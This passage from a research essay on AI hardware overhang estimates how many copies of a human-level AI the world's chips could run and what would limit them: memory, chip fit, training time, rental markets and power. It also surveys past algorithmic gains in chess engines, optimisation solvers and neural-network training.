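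Real machines are slower. When Epoch AI compared its equations with 111 test runs, it had to add a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, which alone would limit a copy to 200 tokens a second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, can make this part of the work about three times as fast. A copy of such a model might therefore reach 20 to 60 times the pace of 10 tokens a second, but spare chips alone wouldn't bring it to a thousand times. Spreading the model over more racks shortens the reading time, but the chips must then wait for one another more often.

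The same limit could prevent a brain-like program from being trained in two weeks. If a step of thought takes a tenth of a second at human speed, it has to finish in 0.13 milliseconds at 780 times that speed, and the delay that Epoch AI found is almost forty times longer. If chips could reach only 20 times human speed, 30 years of experience would take 18 months, and the training cluster would have room for only 20 copies at the end. A developer might avoid this by letting many copies learn different things at once and combining the results, but brains can't do that, and a brain-like program might not be able to either.

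### Memory and bandwidth

The counts so far compare numbers of operations. A copy also needs memory to hold what it knows and what it is working on, and enough bandwidth, which is the rate at which chips can move this information. Epoch AI warned that its H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, where compute is usually the limit. They can be misleading for running a model.

Copies of a language model share one set of parameters, but each needs memory for its own context. For Kimi K2.6, the data stored for 8,000 tokens of context takes up about 280 megabytes. At 128,000 tokens, which a long programming session can easily reach, it takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13,400 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 46,000 copies with the shorter context or about 2,900 with the longer one.

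Longer inputs also reduce output speed. Epoch AI estimated how fast Kimi K2.6 could write if it ran on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI compute. It would write 20 billion tokens a second if it read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, but only 500 million if it read 128,000. At 10 tokens a second per copy, these totals correspond to 2 billion and 50 million copies.

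Dividing the peak speed of the same chips by 2P would have given about 660 billion tokens a second, 33 times more than the first figure and 1,300 times more than the second. Most of the difference comes from reading, since the model processes nine tokens in total for each one it writes in the first case and 129 in the second. The remaining factors of about 4 and 10 come from the extra calculations for long contexts, slow memory and ordinary inefficiency.

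The estimate of a million copies in the training example falls for the same reasons, but by less, because training doesn't reach peak speed either. If training ran at 40% of peak and the new AI behaved like Kimi K2.6, the cluster could run about 80,000 copies with the shorter context and 2,000 with the longer one. The 2,000 figure is pessimistic because Epoch AI treated each request as new, so the model reads all 128,000 tokens again before writing the next 1,000. A copy that stayed on one job could keep its notes in memory.

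How many copies of a brain-like program existing chips could run depends on how much information each copy must store. Byrnes first estimated, partly by comparison with language models, that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or only 0.001 bits per synapse. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would also come to about 10 gigabytes, and he thought that rate was, if anything, too high. He raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word.

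Whether memory reduces the number of copies depends on whether they can share their knowledge. If they are identical and stop learning after training, many can use one stored version, as copies of a language model do. If each keeps learning from its own experience, as people do, each needs its own stored version. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold eight separate minds of 10 gigabytes, close to the ten it could run at 10^14 FLOP/s each. At 100 gigabytes each, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents could hold only about 13 million separate minds, though they have enough computing power to run 160 million.

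Byrnes considered it possible that the argument about memory was wrong and that an AGI would need storage for every synapse, which would take 10 to 100 terabytes. In that case the same chips could hold only 13,000 to 130,000 minds. He also reported an objection from the researcher Jacob Cannell, who thought that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips instead of one because of memory, not compute.

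Byrnes was less worried about bandwidth. An RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second, or 100 gigabytes ten times a second if it had room for that much. But people probably don't use everything they know in each thought. For example, someone may look at a painting and not remember a similar drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. If most knowledge goes unused at any moment, a program organised like a brain would need to read only a small part of its memory at a time.

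### Why published counts differ

In devrandom's calculation, the cluster that trained Llama 3 70B could run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second. The 100-day example above gives only 260,000 at that speed. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, half as many as in the example, which should make the count lower still. The difference comes from the training time. The formula gives devrandom's result if training took about 11 days, because finishing that quickly requires a larger cluster, which can then run more copies.

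The calculation also relies on short contexts. At 2,000 tokens a second, an H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters does 2.8 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 28% of its peak. That isn't far from what chips achieve in training, so it is reasonable here to assume that they run models as efficiently as they train them. That assumption would fail for copies that had to keep a month of project documents in context.

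The writer Holden Karnofsky gave a much larger estimate in 2022. According to Byrnes, he thought that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much compute as running one copy for a year. At a ratio of 300 million, a cluster that trained such an AI in 100 days could run about 1.1 billion copies at once, a thousand times as many as in the example. At 10 tokens a second, the formula gives that result only if the AI learns from about 3 × 10^16 tokens, a thousand times the 30 trillion assumed here. Byrnes believed that Karnofsky had extrapolated from the language models of the time. The estimate therefore assumes that training will grow in a particular way, and an algorithm that learned from less data would not follow that trend.

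Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.6, equivalent to 50 million to 2 billion copies, is high for a different reason. At 10 tokens a second, the model needs only 6.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain. Epoch AI chose it as an example of a capable open model and guessed that it was significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A program that could replace a human researcher might have 100 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6. The same chips would then run about 500,000 to 20 million copies, if the program's other hardware requirements grew in proportion.

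## What would delay or limit the use of those chips

The counts of copies are based on the assumption that a working program could start on every chip at once. First, somebody has to adapt the program to the chips, train it and get control of enough machines. A company that already runs a million chips might do this in weeks, while a small team might need many months. Even then, a million copies may not do a million times as much useful work as one.

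### Whether the program suits the chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the components by 1989, but the general-purpose processors of the time were bad at multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of what a neural network does. Neural networks became practical only after researchers turned to graphics processors (GPUs), which chipmakers had designed for images and video games.

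AI chips are now so specialised for matrix arithmetic that other methods can run poorly on them. Hooker gave the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s on its matrix units at 16-bit precision, but only about 6.7 × 10^13 on its general-purpose units at 32-bit precision. A program that could use only the general-purpose units would have about a fifteenth of the computing power. If each copy of the program needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's chips at the end of 2025 could run about one million copies instead of 16 million.

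Newer chips are even more specialised. The B300 accounts for most of the computing power Nvidia now sells, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It has very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, but it does 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, at about a twenty-fifth of the H100's speed. Counts in H100-equivalents don't show these differences because they reflect only 8-bit speed.

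Even a language model may run well on one AI chip and poorly on another. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave the example of DeepSeek in an interview reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. The Chinese company shaped its models for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, and they run poorly on TPUs, even though TPUs run all of Google DeepMind's models. Patel also estimated that improving the chips, the model and the software between them separately might yield an eightfold gain, while designing all three together could yield a hundredfold gain. On those numbers, a program not yet tuned to its hardware could start out a dozen times less efficient than it would later become.

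How much this matters depends on what hardware researchers are using when they find the algorithm. Most of them test ideas on GPUs, so an idea that runs badly on GPUs is less likely to look promising. Hooker's argument therefore suggests that a poor fit would usually delay the discovery, and that an algorithm which already works on GPUs could easily be run on more of them. But if somebody develops the algorithm on ordinary processors or an experimental chip, most of the world's AI chips shouldn't count towards H, the hardware available to run it.

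Programmers can sometimes fix a poor fit between a program and the available chips quickly. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. If the program needs a new chip, developing one takes much longer. Hooker estimated that a new generation takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million to develop. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch today, with AI methods changing in months and hardware over years.

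### Training the first system

A new kind of program may have to learn before it can do anything useful. If C is the number of operations that training requires, H the peak speed of the cluster and u the fraction of that speed it achieves, training takes

T = C / (H × u)

seconds. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list what determines C, including the size of the system, the amount and quality of the data, how many times the system goes through the data, and the training algorithm. With H100s running at 40% of their peak, the times are:

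| Operations needed for training | On 1,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 790 years | 8 years |

The same algorithm could therefore take a month in one organisation and eight years in another. Epoch AI estimated that a large developer with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

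The table covers one successful run, and developers rarely succeed on the first attempt. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers much smaller than OpenAI, resembled it in spending most of their research compute budgets on something other than final training runs. Experiments also tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A team with an entirely new algorithm would have less experience to guide it, so a one-month run could easily follow six months of trials.

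More chips can't shorten training if the program has to learn from events that can't be sped up. Suppose it needs a year of experience handling real objects, or carrying out month-long projects and seeing how they end. One copy would take at least a year to get that experience, however large the cluster. Giving a thousand copies different experiences would help only if the developer could combine what they learn. Language models avoid the problem because most of their training text exists before training begins.

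### Getting control of the chips

After training, a large developer can start by running the new program on chips it already controls. At the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research was roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI could move all of that to the program without turning away customers. It rents nearly all of its chips, but already has them under contract. Such companies do move compute between projects. Ojha reports in *The Compute Crunch* that OpenAI shelved its video generator Sora in 2026 partly to free chips for other uses.

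A small team that found the algorithm would have to get access to chips from the companies that own them. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of them rent compute to anyone who can pay, but they can refuse a customer. Sastry and colleagues point out that it is much easier to deny people access to chips than to data, algorithms or trained models.

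A team could start with a modest sum. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals and were advertised at $3.53. At $2.74, a team with $1 million could rent 500 H100s for a month. Suppose each chip runs one copy of the AI, and customers pay $50 an hour for each copy's work. The team would take in $18 million in the first month. If it spent all its revenue on renting more chips at the same price, it would have about 9,000 in the second month, 170,000 in the third and three million in the fourth.

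The rental price would rise, however. Nobody can produce millions of additional chips within a few months, so the team would have to outbid the people already using them. Once others knew what the program could do, chip owners would have no reason to accept $2.74 for an hour that could earn $50. At $25 an hour, the team could only double its number of chips each month. As the rent approached $50, growth would stop and the chip owners would collect nearly all the profit. An hour's work would also earn less as more copies of the program competed for the same customers. The team might do better to sell the program to a large cloud company, which would also be the fastest way to get it onto millions of chips.

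Chip rents have already reacted strongly to much smaller changes in demand. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100's rental price rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 in early September, apparently because companies that couldn't get enough newer chips turned to old ones. A month later, in *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) still described compute as scarce.

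By the end of November, AI chips had become easier and cheaper to rent. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, SpaceX, which owns some of the largest AI data centres, cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after Hopper) from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, described "a sudden overhang of supply", and *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some AI companies had begun to resell rented capacity left idle between training runs. Rents had fallen from a very high peak, however, and the B200, a common Blackwell chip, still cost 48% more to rent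 than in late August.

Leasing those 50,000 H200s would cost a team with a new algorithm $6 million a day. If each chip could run one copy of the program, the team would have the equivalent of a large company's workforce. But the team could lose the lease, because either side can end SpaceX's contracts on 90 days' notice. If the program proved as valuable as the team hoped, SpaceX could ask for far more money three months later.

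There may also be a lot of unused capacity that never reaches the rental market. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* covered a 2026 report that put GPU utilisation at 5%. The report attributed this to hoarding by companies that reserve chips early because they expect long waits. The figure is unlikely to apply to the largest AI developers, and outsiders can't use idle chips that are under contract. But if the organisations holding those chips got a copy of the program, they could run it without giving up much of their present work.

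### Power and networking

Chips that are already running have electricity and cooling, so switching them to another program requires no new power stations. Electricity would also be a small part of the cost of renting the chips. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 11 cents an hour.

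Power matters more for later growth. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, even without the rest of the data centre. Ten times as many chips of the same kind would need more than 100 gigawatts. But chips get more efficient, and developers can install them quickly where a building and a power connection are ready. Epoch AI reported that the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to do this in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will double in almost nine months and grow tenfold in about two and a half years.

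Whether networking is a limit depends on how many chips one copy of the program needs. A copy that fits on one chip can run anywhere, and copies in different cities need to exchange only messages and files. If a copy needs thousands of chips, they must constantly exchange intermediate results, so it can run only in a large data centre with fast internal connections. *The Utilization Gap*, by chiponmyshoulder, explains that adding chips can reduce the share of time each one spends on useful work if the network can't keep up. Training also needs fast connections, because the chips must keep combining what they have learned. A small team whose program fits on one chip could therefore rent scattered chips to run copies of it, but might still need a single large cluster to train it.

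### How much work a million copies could do

A million copies of the AI could get through nearly a million times as much work as one copy if the work divides into separate tasks, such as answering customers or looking for security flaws in different programs. Research on a single problem would gain less from the extra copies, because researchers duplicate each other's work, some steps depend on earlier results, and experiments need chips of their own.

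Economists often model this by making the pace of research proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. Charles Jones used this form in an influential 1995 model of economic growth. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace, and lower values mean that more of the extra effort goes to waste. To include experiments, one can add the compute available for them, K:

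pace of research = constant × L^λ × K^β

Here β (beta) measures how much additional experimental compute helps. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers gains a million copies that are as good as they are, so L grows about a thousandfold. If λ is 0.5, research goes 32 times as fast. If the copies also occupy half of the chips that the laboratory used for experiments, and β is also 0.5, research goes only 22 times as fast. With these values, research goes fastest if the laboratory keeps half of all its chips for experiments, so a sensible owner would run only half as many copies as the hardware allows.

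Nobody knows the true values, and the result depends heavily on λ. At 0.8, the thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up research 250 times, before accounting for any loss of experimental compute. The formula may also overestimate the speedup, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If a fifth of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten or skip, even an unlimited number of researchers could finish it at most five times faster.

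People who expect a very rapid acceleration usually reply that better researchers would choose their experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones. That is plausible, but computing power for experiments is scarce even for human researchers. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Clark and colleagues reported that less than two years later, Google cut one of his teams' computing power in favour of another project, and Shazeer soon left for OpenAI. A million artificial researchers would have far more ideas to test on the same machines.

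### How long each limit would last

Most of these delays can overlap. For example, a team can look for money and chips while it is training the program, and early copies could help adapt it to other hardware. The table gives rough durations for two possible discoverers, assuming the algorithm already runs reasonably well on GPUs.

| Duration | Company with a million AI chips | Team with a hundred AI chips |
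|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Switching its research chips to the program; a training run of 10^26 FLOP | Renting a few hundred chips at the market price |
| Months | Failed training attempts; adapting the program to other chips; doubling its hardware | The same technical work; raising money; renting or buying access to large clusters |
| Years | Increasing its hardware tenfold; experiments that nobody can speed up | The same, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP if it can't get more chips |

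An algorithm that suited only a new kind of chip would delay both by two or three years, as would a program that had to learn for that long in real time. Without such a delay, the large company could have hundreds of thousands of copies within a few months of the algorithm's discovery, if each copy needs no more than one chip. Its research would speed up by a much smaller factor than the number of copies, but work that is easy to divide among them could change almost as fast as the copies appeared.

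## What past algorithms gained on old hardware

Better software has repeatedly let computers do jobs that once needed far more powerful machines. If the same happens with human-level AI, existing chips will run more copies of it. Researchers have measured such gains in several fields by running new programs on old hardware, or old programs on new hardware. But they measured tasks that computers could already do, so the results are better evidence about how much less computing power a working AI might come to need than about how suddenly the first one would appear.

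### Chess on a 1994 computer

Chess programs have a long history and a common measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the points in their games. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2850. Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 chips designed for chess.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the pseudonymous writer hippke estimated how little hardware a modern chess program would have needed to play as well as Kasparov. The program was Stockfish 8, released in 2016, which chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. hippke limited the number of positions it could examine, which had much the same effect as running it on a slower computer. After running 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish and slowed-down versions of itself and older programs,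 hippke converted each limit into a processor speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and then into a year.

On 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell to 2850 at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), and a 100-megahertz Intel 486, a 1994 desktop processor, runs at 70 MIPS. With that program, an ordinary PC could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. The largest reduction in compute that hippke found was a factor of between 100 and 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

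The gain was smaller on even older machines, which examine so few positions that no program can play well on them. Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a neural network, played worse than Stockfish 8 on slow hardware. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with half the compute. A large network might not fit in an old computer's memory.

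A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke replaced the MIPS figures with measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on particular processors. By these measurements, Stockfish 8 needed a PC from 1997 to match Kasparov. The PC programs actually available did not reach that level until about 2006, so the gap was still about ten years. The result also depends heavily on the standard of play. At 17.5 million positions per move, halving the search lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points, while going from 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowered it by 335.

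### Old standards and new ones

Programmers adapt their software to the computers of their day, which complicates comparisons across decades. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano proposed two matches to separate this effect from general improvement. A match on old hardware would show how little compute the new program needs to beat the old one. A match on new hardware would show how many times more compute the old program needs to catch up, a multiple known as the compute-equivalent gain.

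Estimates of how much compute better chess software saves differ greatly with the standard of play. According to one comparison based on hippke's graphs, a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. The gain is far larger at modern standards of play. Zhukov (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, cites a match in which Fruit, a strong program from 2005, had 1,000 times as much thinking time as a 2020 version of Stockfish and still lost heavily. The fiftyfold figure is the better guide to how many more copies of a human-level AI could run after its software improves, because it compares programs at a level of ability the old one had already reached.

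In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke compared two versions of Stockfish released about eight years apart. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, while good desktop processors had become only eight times faster. An eightfold speed-up closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, and better software accounted for the other 50% to 70%. All the games were very fast, and the split might differ in slower ones. Rebel 6.0, a much older program, lost all 1,000 of its games, so that test gave no usable number.

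*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes a larger share of progress to hardware, with computing power accounting for 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. It also found that performance in these fields rose by steady amounts only when computing power grew exponentially. That fits hippke's finding that extra compute adds less and less to a strong program.

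### Games that nobody could have played in 1994

The 486 result may overstate the gain, because hippke gave Stockfish 8 a gigabyte of memory at every speed, far more than an ordinary PC had in 1994. But hippke thought this exaggerated the gain by less than a year of hardware progress, and later tests suggested that memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

A bigger problem is that programmers test each change to Stockfish by having the new version play thousands of fast games against the old one. According to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, by June 2026 these tests had used more than 20,200 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games. If a modern processor is 500 times as fast as a 486, the same tests would have taken 486s about ten million years. Stockfish 8 benefited only from the games played before its release, but even those were far more than a programmer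 could have run in 1994.

A 1994 PC could have run something like Stockfish 8, but its developers couldn't have done the tuning that produced it on 1994 hardware. This weakens the idea that discovery is independent of hardware. It doesn't reduce the number of copies that existing machines can run after the discovery, because developers need to do the tuning only once.

Recent versions of Stockfish combine search with a small neural network, which makes it harder to separate hardware gains from software gains. In the discussion that Zhukov contributed to, the veteran chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued that most of the progress came from hardware, because the new methods need fast processors and plenty of memory. Another programmer replied that he had fit such a network into 320 kilobytes. Zhukov also cited an estimate that Stockfish 17.1 would play at about the level of the best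 humans if it examined only 100 positions a second. A 286 processor from the 1980s might be fast enough for that, but it wouldn't have nearly enough memory for the network.

### The 43-million-fold speed-up

Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule that meets every order. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gives an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, quoted in brianpeiris's *Algorithms Rule Performance*. A production planning model solved with linear programming would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms, for a combined speedup of 43 million.

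The 82-year computation time is an estimate based partly on measurements in Bixby (2017), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Bixby ran successive versions of the solver CPLEX on the same 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a measured speedup of about 43,500 times from software alone. The 82 years come from multiplying 29.8 days by an estimated thousandfold improvement in processors.

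The weakness is that this was a single model, which was enormous by the standards of 1988. It had 401,640 constraints, while an airline problem that people considered unsolvable in the mid-1980s had 4,420. As with chess at modern standards, the old software was running at a scale it wasn't designed for.

Averages over many problems are much lower. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) estimates that hardware became about 20 times faster over those two decades. It estimates that over the same period algorithms became about nine times faster for linear programs, and about 50 times faster when some variables had to be whole numbers. The paper cautions that results varied widely and that the averages understate progress, because modern solvers can finish many problems that the old ones could not.

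Bixby reported a much larger gain for integer programs, in which some or all quantities must be whole numbers. He found that software alone had become over 1.3 million times faster since 1991. By his estimate, modern software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a modern machine. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, pointed out that Bixby, who designed the benchmark, was chief executive of the solver company Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. But Bixby stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, which made the slowest old solvers look faster than they were.

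Some of this improvement came from ideas that were decades old. Mathematicians had published methods for tightening integer programs from 1957 onwards, but commercial solvers used a simpler approach until 1998. CPLEX then adopted many of the old ideas in one version, and Bixby, in his chart of its progress, attributes the resulting jump to mining a "theoretical backlog".

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers check whether any combination of true and false values can make a logical formula true. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, compared modern solvers on 20-year-old hardware with 20-year-old solvers on modern hardware. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the two combinations solved a similar number of problems. Software had therefore contributed about as much as hardware to the improvement.

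The nearest thing to an overhang in this field came recently, when a new algorithm let linear programming solvers make good use of GPUs, which were already plentiful. Standard methods ran poorly on GPUs, so solvers could make little use of the most powerful chips. In 2021 researchers published a version of a simpler method, built mostly from operations that GPUs do well. *Mathematical Programming in the Era of AI* (Ye, 2026) reports that a conventional solver needed 16.5 hours in 2019 for a problem with 19.7 million constraints. The new method took 27 minutes on one H100 by 2024, and 247 seconds on eight by March 2026. However, it gives less precise answers and converges slowly on difficult problems. Ye put the average improvement in linear programming over the past four years, excluding hardware gains, at only 3.5 times.

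### Training neural networks

Most of the gains in chess and optimisation reduced the computation needed to run programs. Machine learning researchers have more often measured how much computation training takes.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning. They retrained each design from scratch until it reached AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

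Two choices affected this number. AlexNet's creators trained it for 90 passes through the data, although it was almost as accurate after 62. If they had stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30 times. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the later networks adjusted their learning rate, which often increased the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

Their breakdown also shows why a gain in training efficiency can be a poor guide to how many copies of a model the same chips can run. EfficientNet, the 2019 design, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet, but its operations per pass fell only by half. Running it on one image would also take about half as many operations, so the same chips could process only twice as many images as with AlexNet. ShuffleNet, which needed more computation to train than EfficientNet, could process about 5.5 times as many as AlexNet.

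In 2019, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips, which took a week and cost about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs $73, about 600 times less.

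Byrnes suggested one plausible way to divide up the saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---:|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Optimisation for the particular chips and training set-up | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, or to 100 without the hardware factor. If the other improvements had worked equally well on the 2019 chips, OpenAI could have trained an equivalent model in under two hours. But Byrnes made the split to check whether his general view was plausible, and he didn't measure each factor. He also said he had no experience training language models.

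The largest factor is data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from carefully selected educational text. A reader noted that software had selected the text. If that software relied on later language models, part of the gain resembles Stockfish's tuning, because it depends on computation that nobody could have done in 2019. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to learn without such text, in which case this factor would largely disappear.

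Other estimates of progress in language models are higher than Byrnes's. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes argued that Epoch AI's figure includes the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, an older network design, as models got bigger. He suspected that Amodei had counted some hardware gains twice. He estimated that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, came to less than tenfold. Readers replied that the research behind this estimate covered only a few of more than 40 innovations, at a small scale that could hide their benefits.

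### Large gains that arrived slowly

Spreading each gain evenly over its period makes the cases easier to compare:

| Case | Period | Software gain | Software, per year | Hardware, per year | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| One large planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Bixby |
| Linear programs, average | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Koch and colleagues |
| Integer programs, average | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Koch and colleagues |
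| Stockfish | 2013–2021 | 32 | 1.5 | 1.3 | hippke |
| AlexNet-level training | 2012–2019 | 44 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Hernandez and Brown |
| GPT-2-level training, including data | 2019–2026 | 100 | 1.9 | 1.3 | Byrnes |

Even at the fastest rate in the table, efficiency only doubles each year. At 1.7 times a year, a tenfold gain takes more than four years. If a human-level program improved at that pace, the number of copies the same hardware could run would rise quickly by economic standards, but not suddenly.

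Chess programs also improved fairly smoothly at the time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years, and hippke thought it came from a peculiarity of that rating list.

The choice of cases may explain some of this smoothness, since a problem solved by a single idea would leave no long record to measure. One reader told Christiano that chess has a long, consistent record because no breakthrough ever solved it. Christiano replied that he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about, and that he would like to study any that existed. The measured cases therefore make gradual improvement the better guess for an established method, but they are weaker evidence about a method that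 doesn't work at all until somebody finds a missing piece.

### Technologies that stopped and restarted

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked at technologies whose progress stopped while something they depended on kept improving, to see whether they caught up suddenly afterward. He was concerned with "overhang" in the policy sense, a leap in AI after governments lift a ban of several years.

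Heninger went through several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technological progress. He looked for cases in which progress followed a clear trend, paused because of an outside cause, and then grew rapidly back to the trend. He concluded that there were none.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engines continued to improve. Private buyers could rarely get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the earlier trend before progress paused again. Heninger added that few people had spent much money on the record. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

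He also considered Prohibition in the United States, which lasted from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He noted that supporters of nuclear power hope lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold. They don't expect the millionfold fall that would come from extending the 1960s trend to the present.

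Heninger offered several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences stopped experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines followed when the halt ended. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, and the workers may be slow to return. Finally, a paused industry buys less from its suppliers, so they have less reason to improve their products.

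The points about bans and lost investors don't apply to an algorithm that researchers are still free to look for, although a long run of failures could also drive people away. The point about suppliers does apply, because recent hardware growth depends on demand for AI, whereas record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines.

In reply, one reader suggested naval rearmament as an example. The treaty that followed the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 restricted battleship building until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States then built carriers rapidly during the Second World War, and by the reader's count its carrier strength grew about eightfold. Heninger found a possible jump in the total tonnage of the US navy, and perhaps Italy's, but not in the tonnage of the other great powers' navies. A naval writer convinced him that the data were unreliable,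 in places by a factor of ten. The treaty's role is also doubtful, since a war with Japan would have led the United States to build many carriers even without it.

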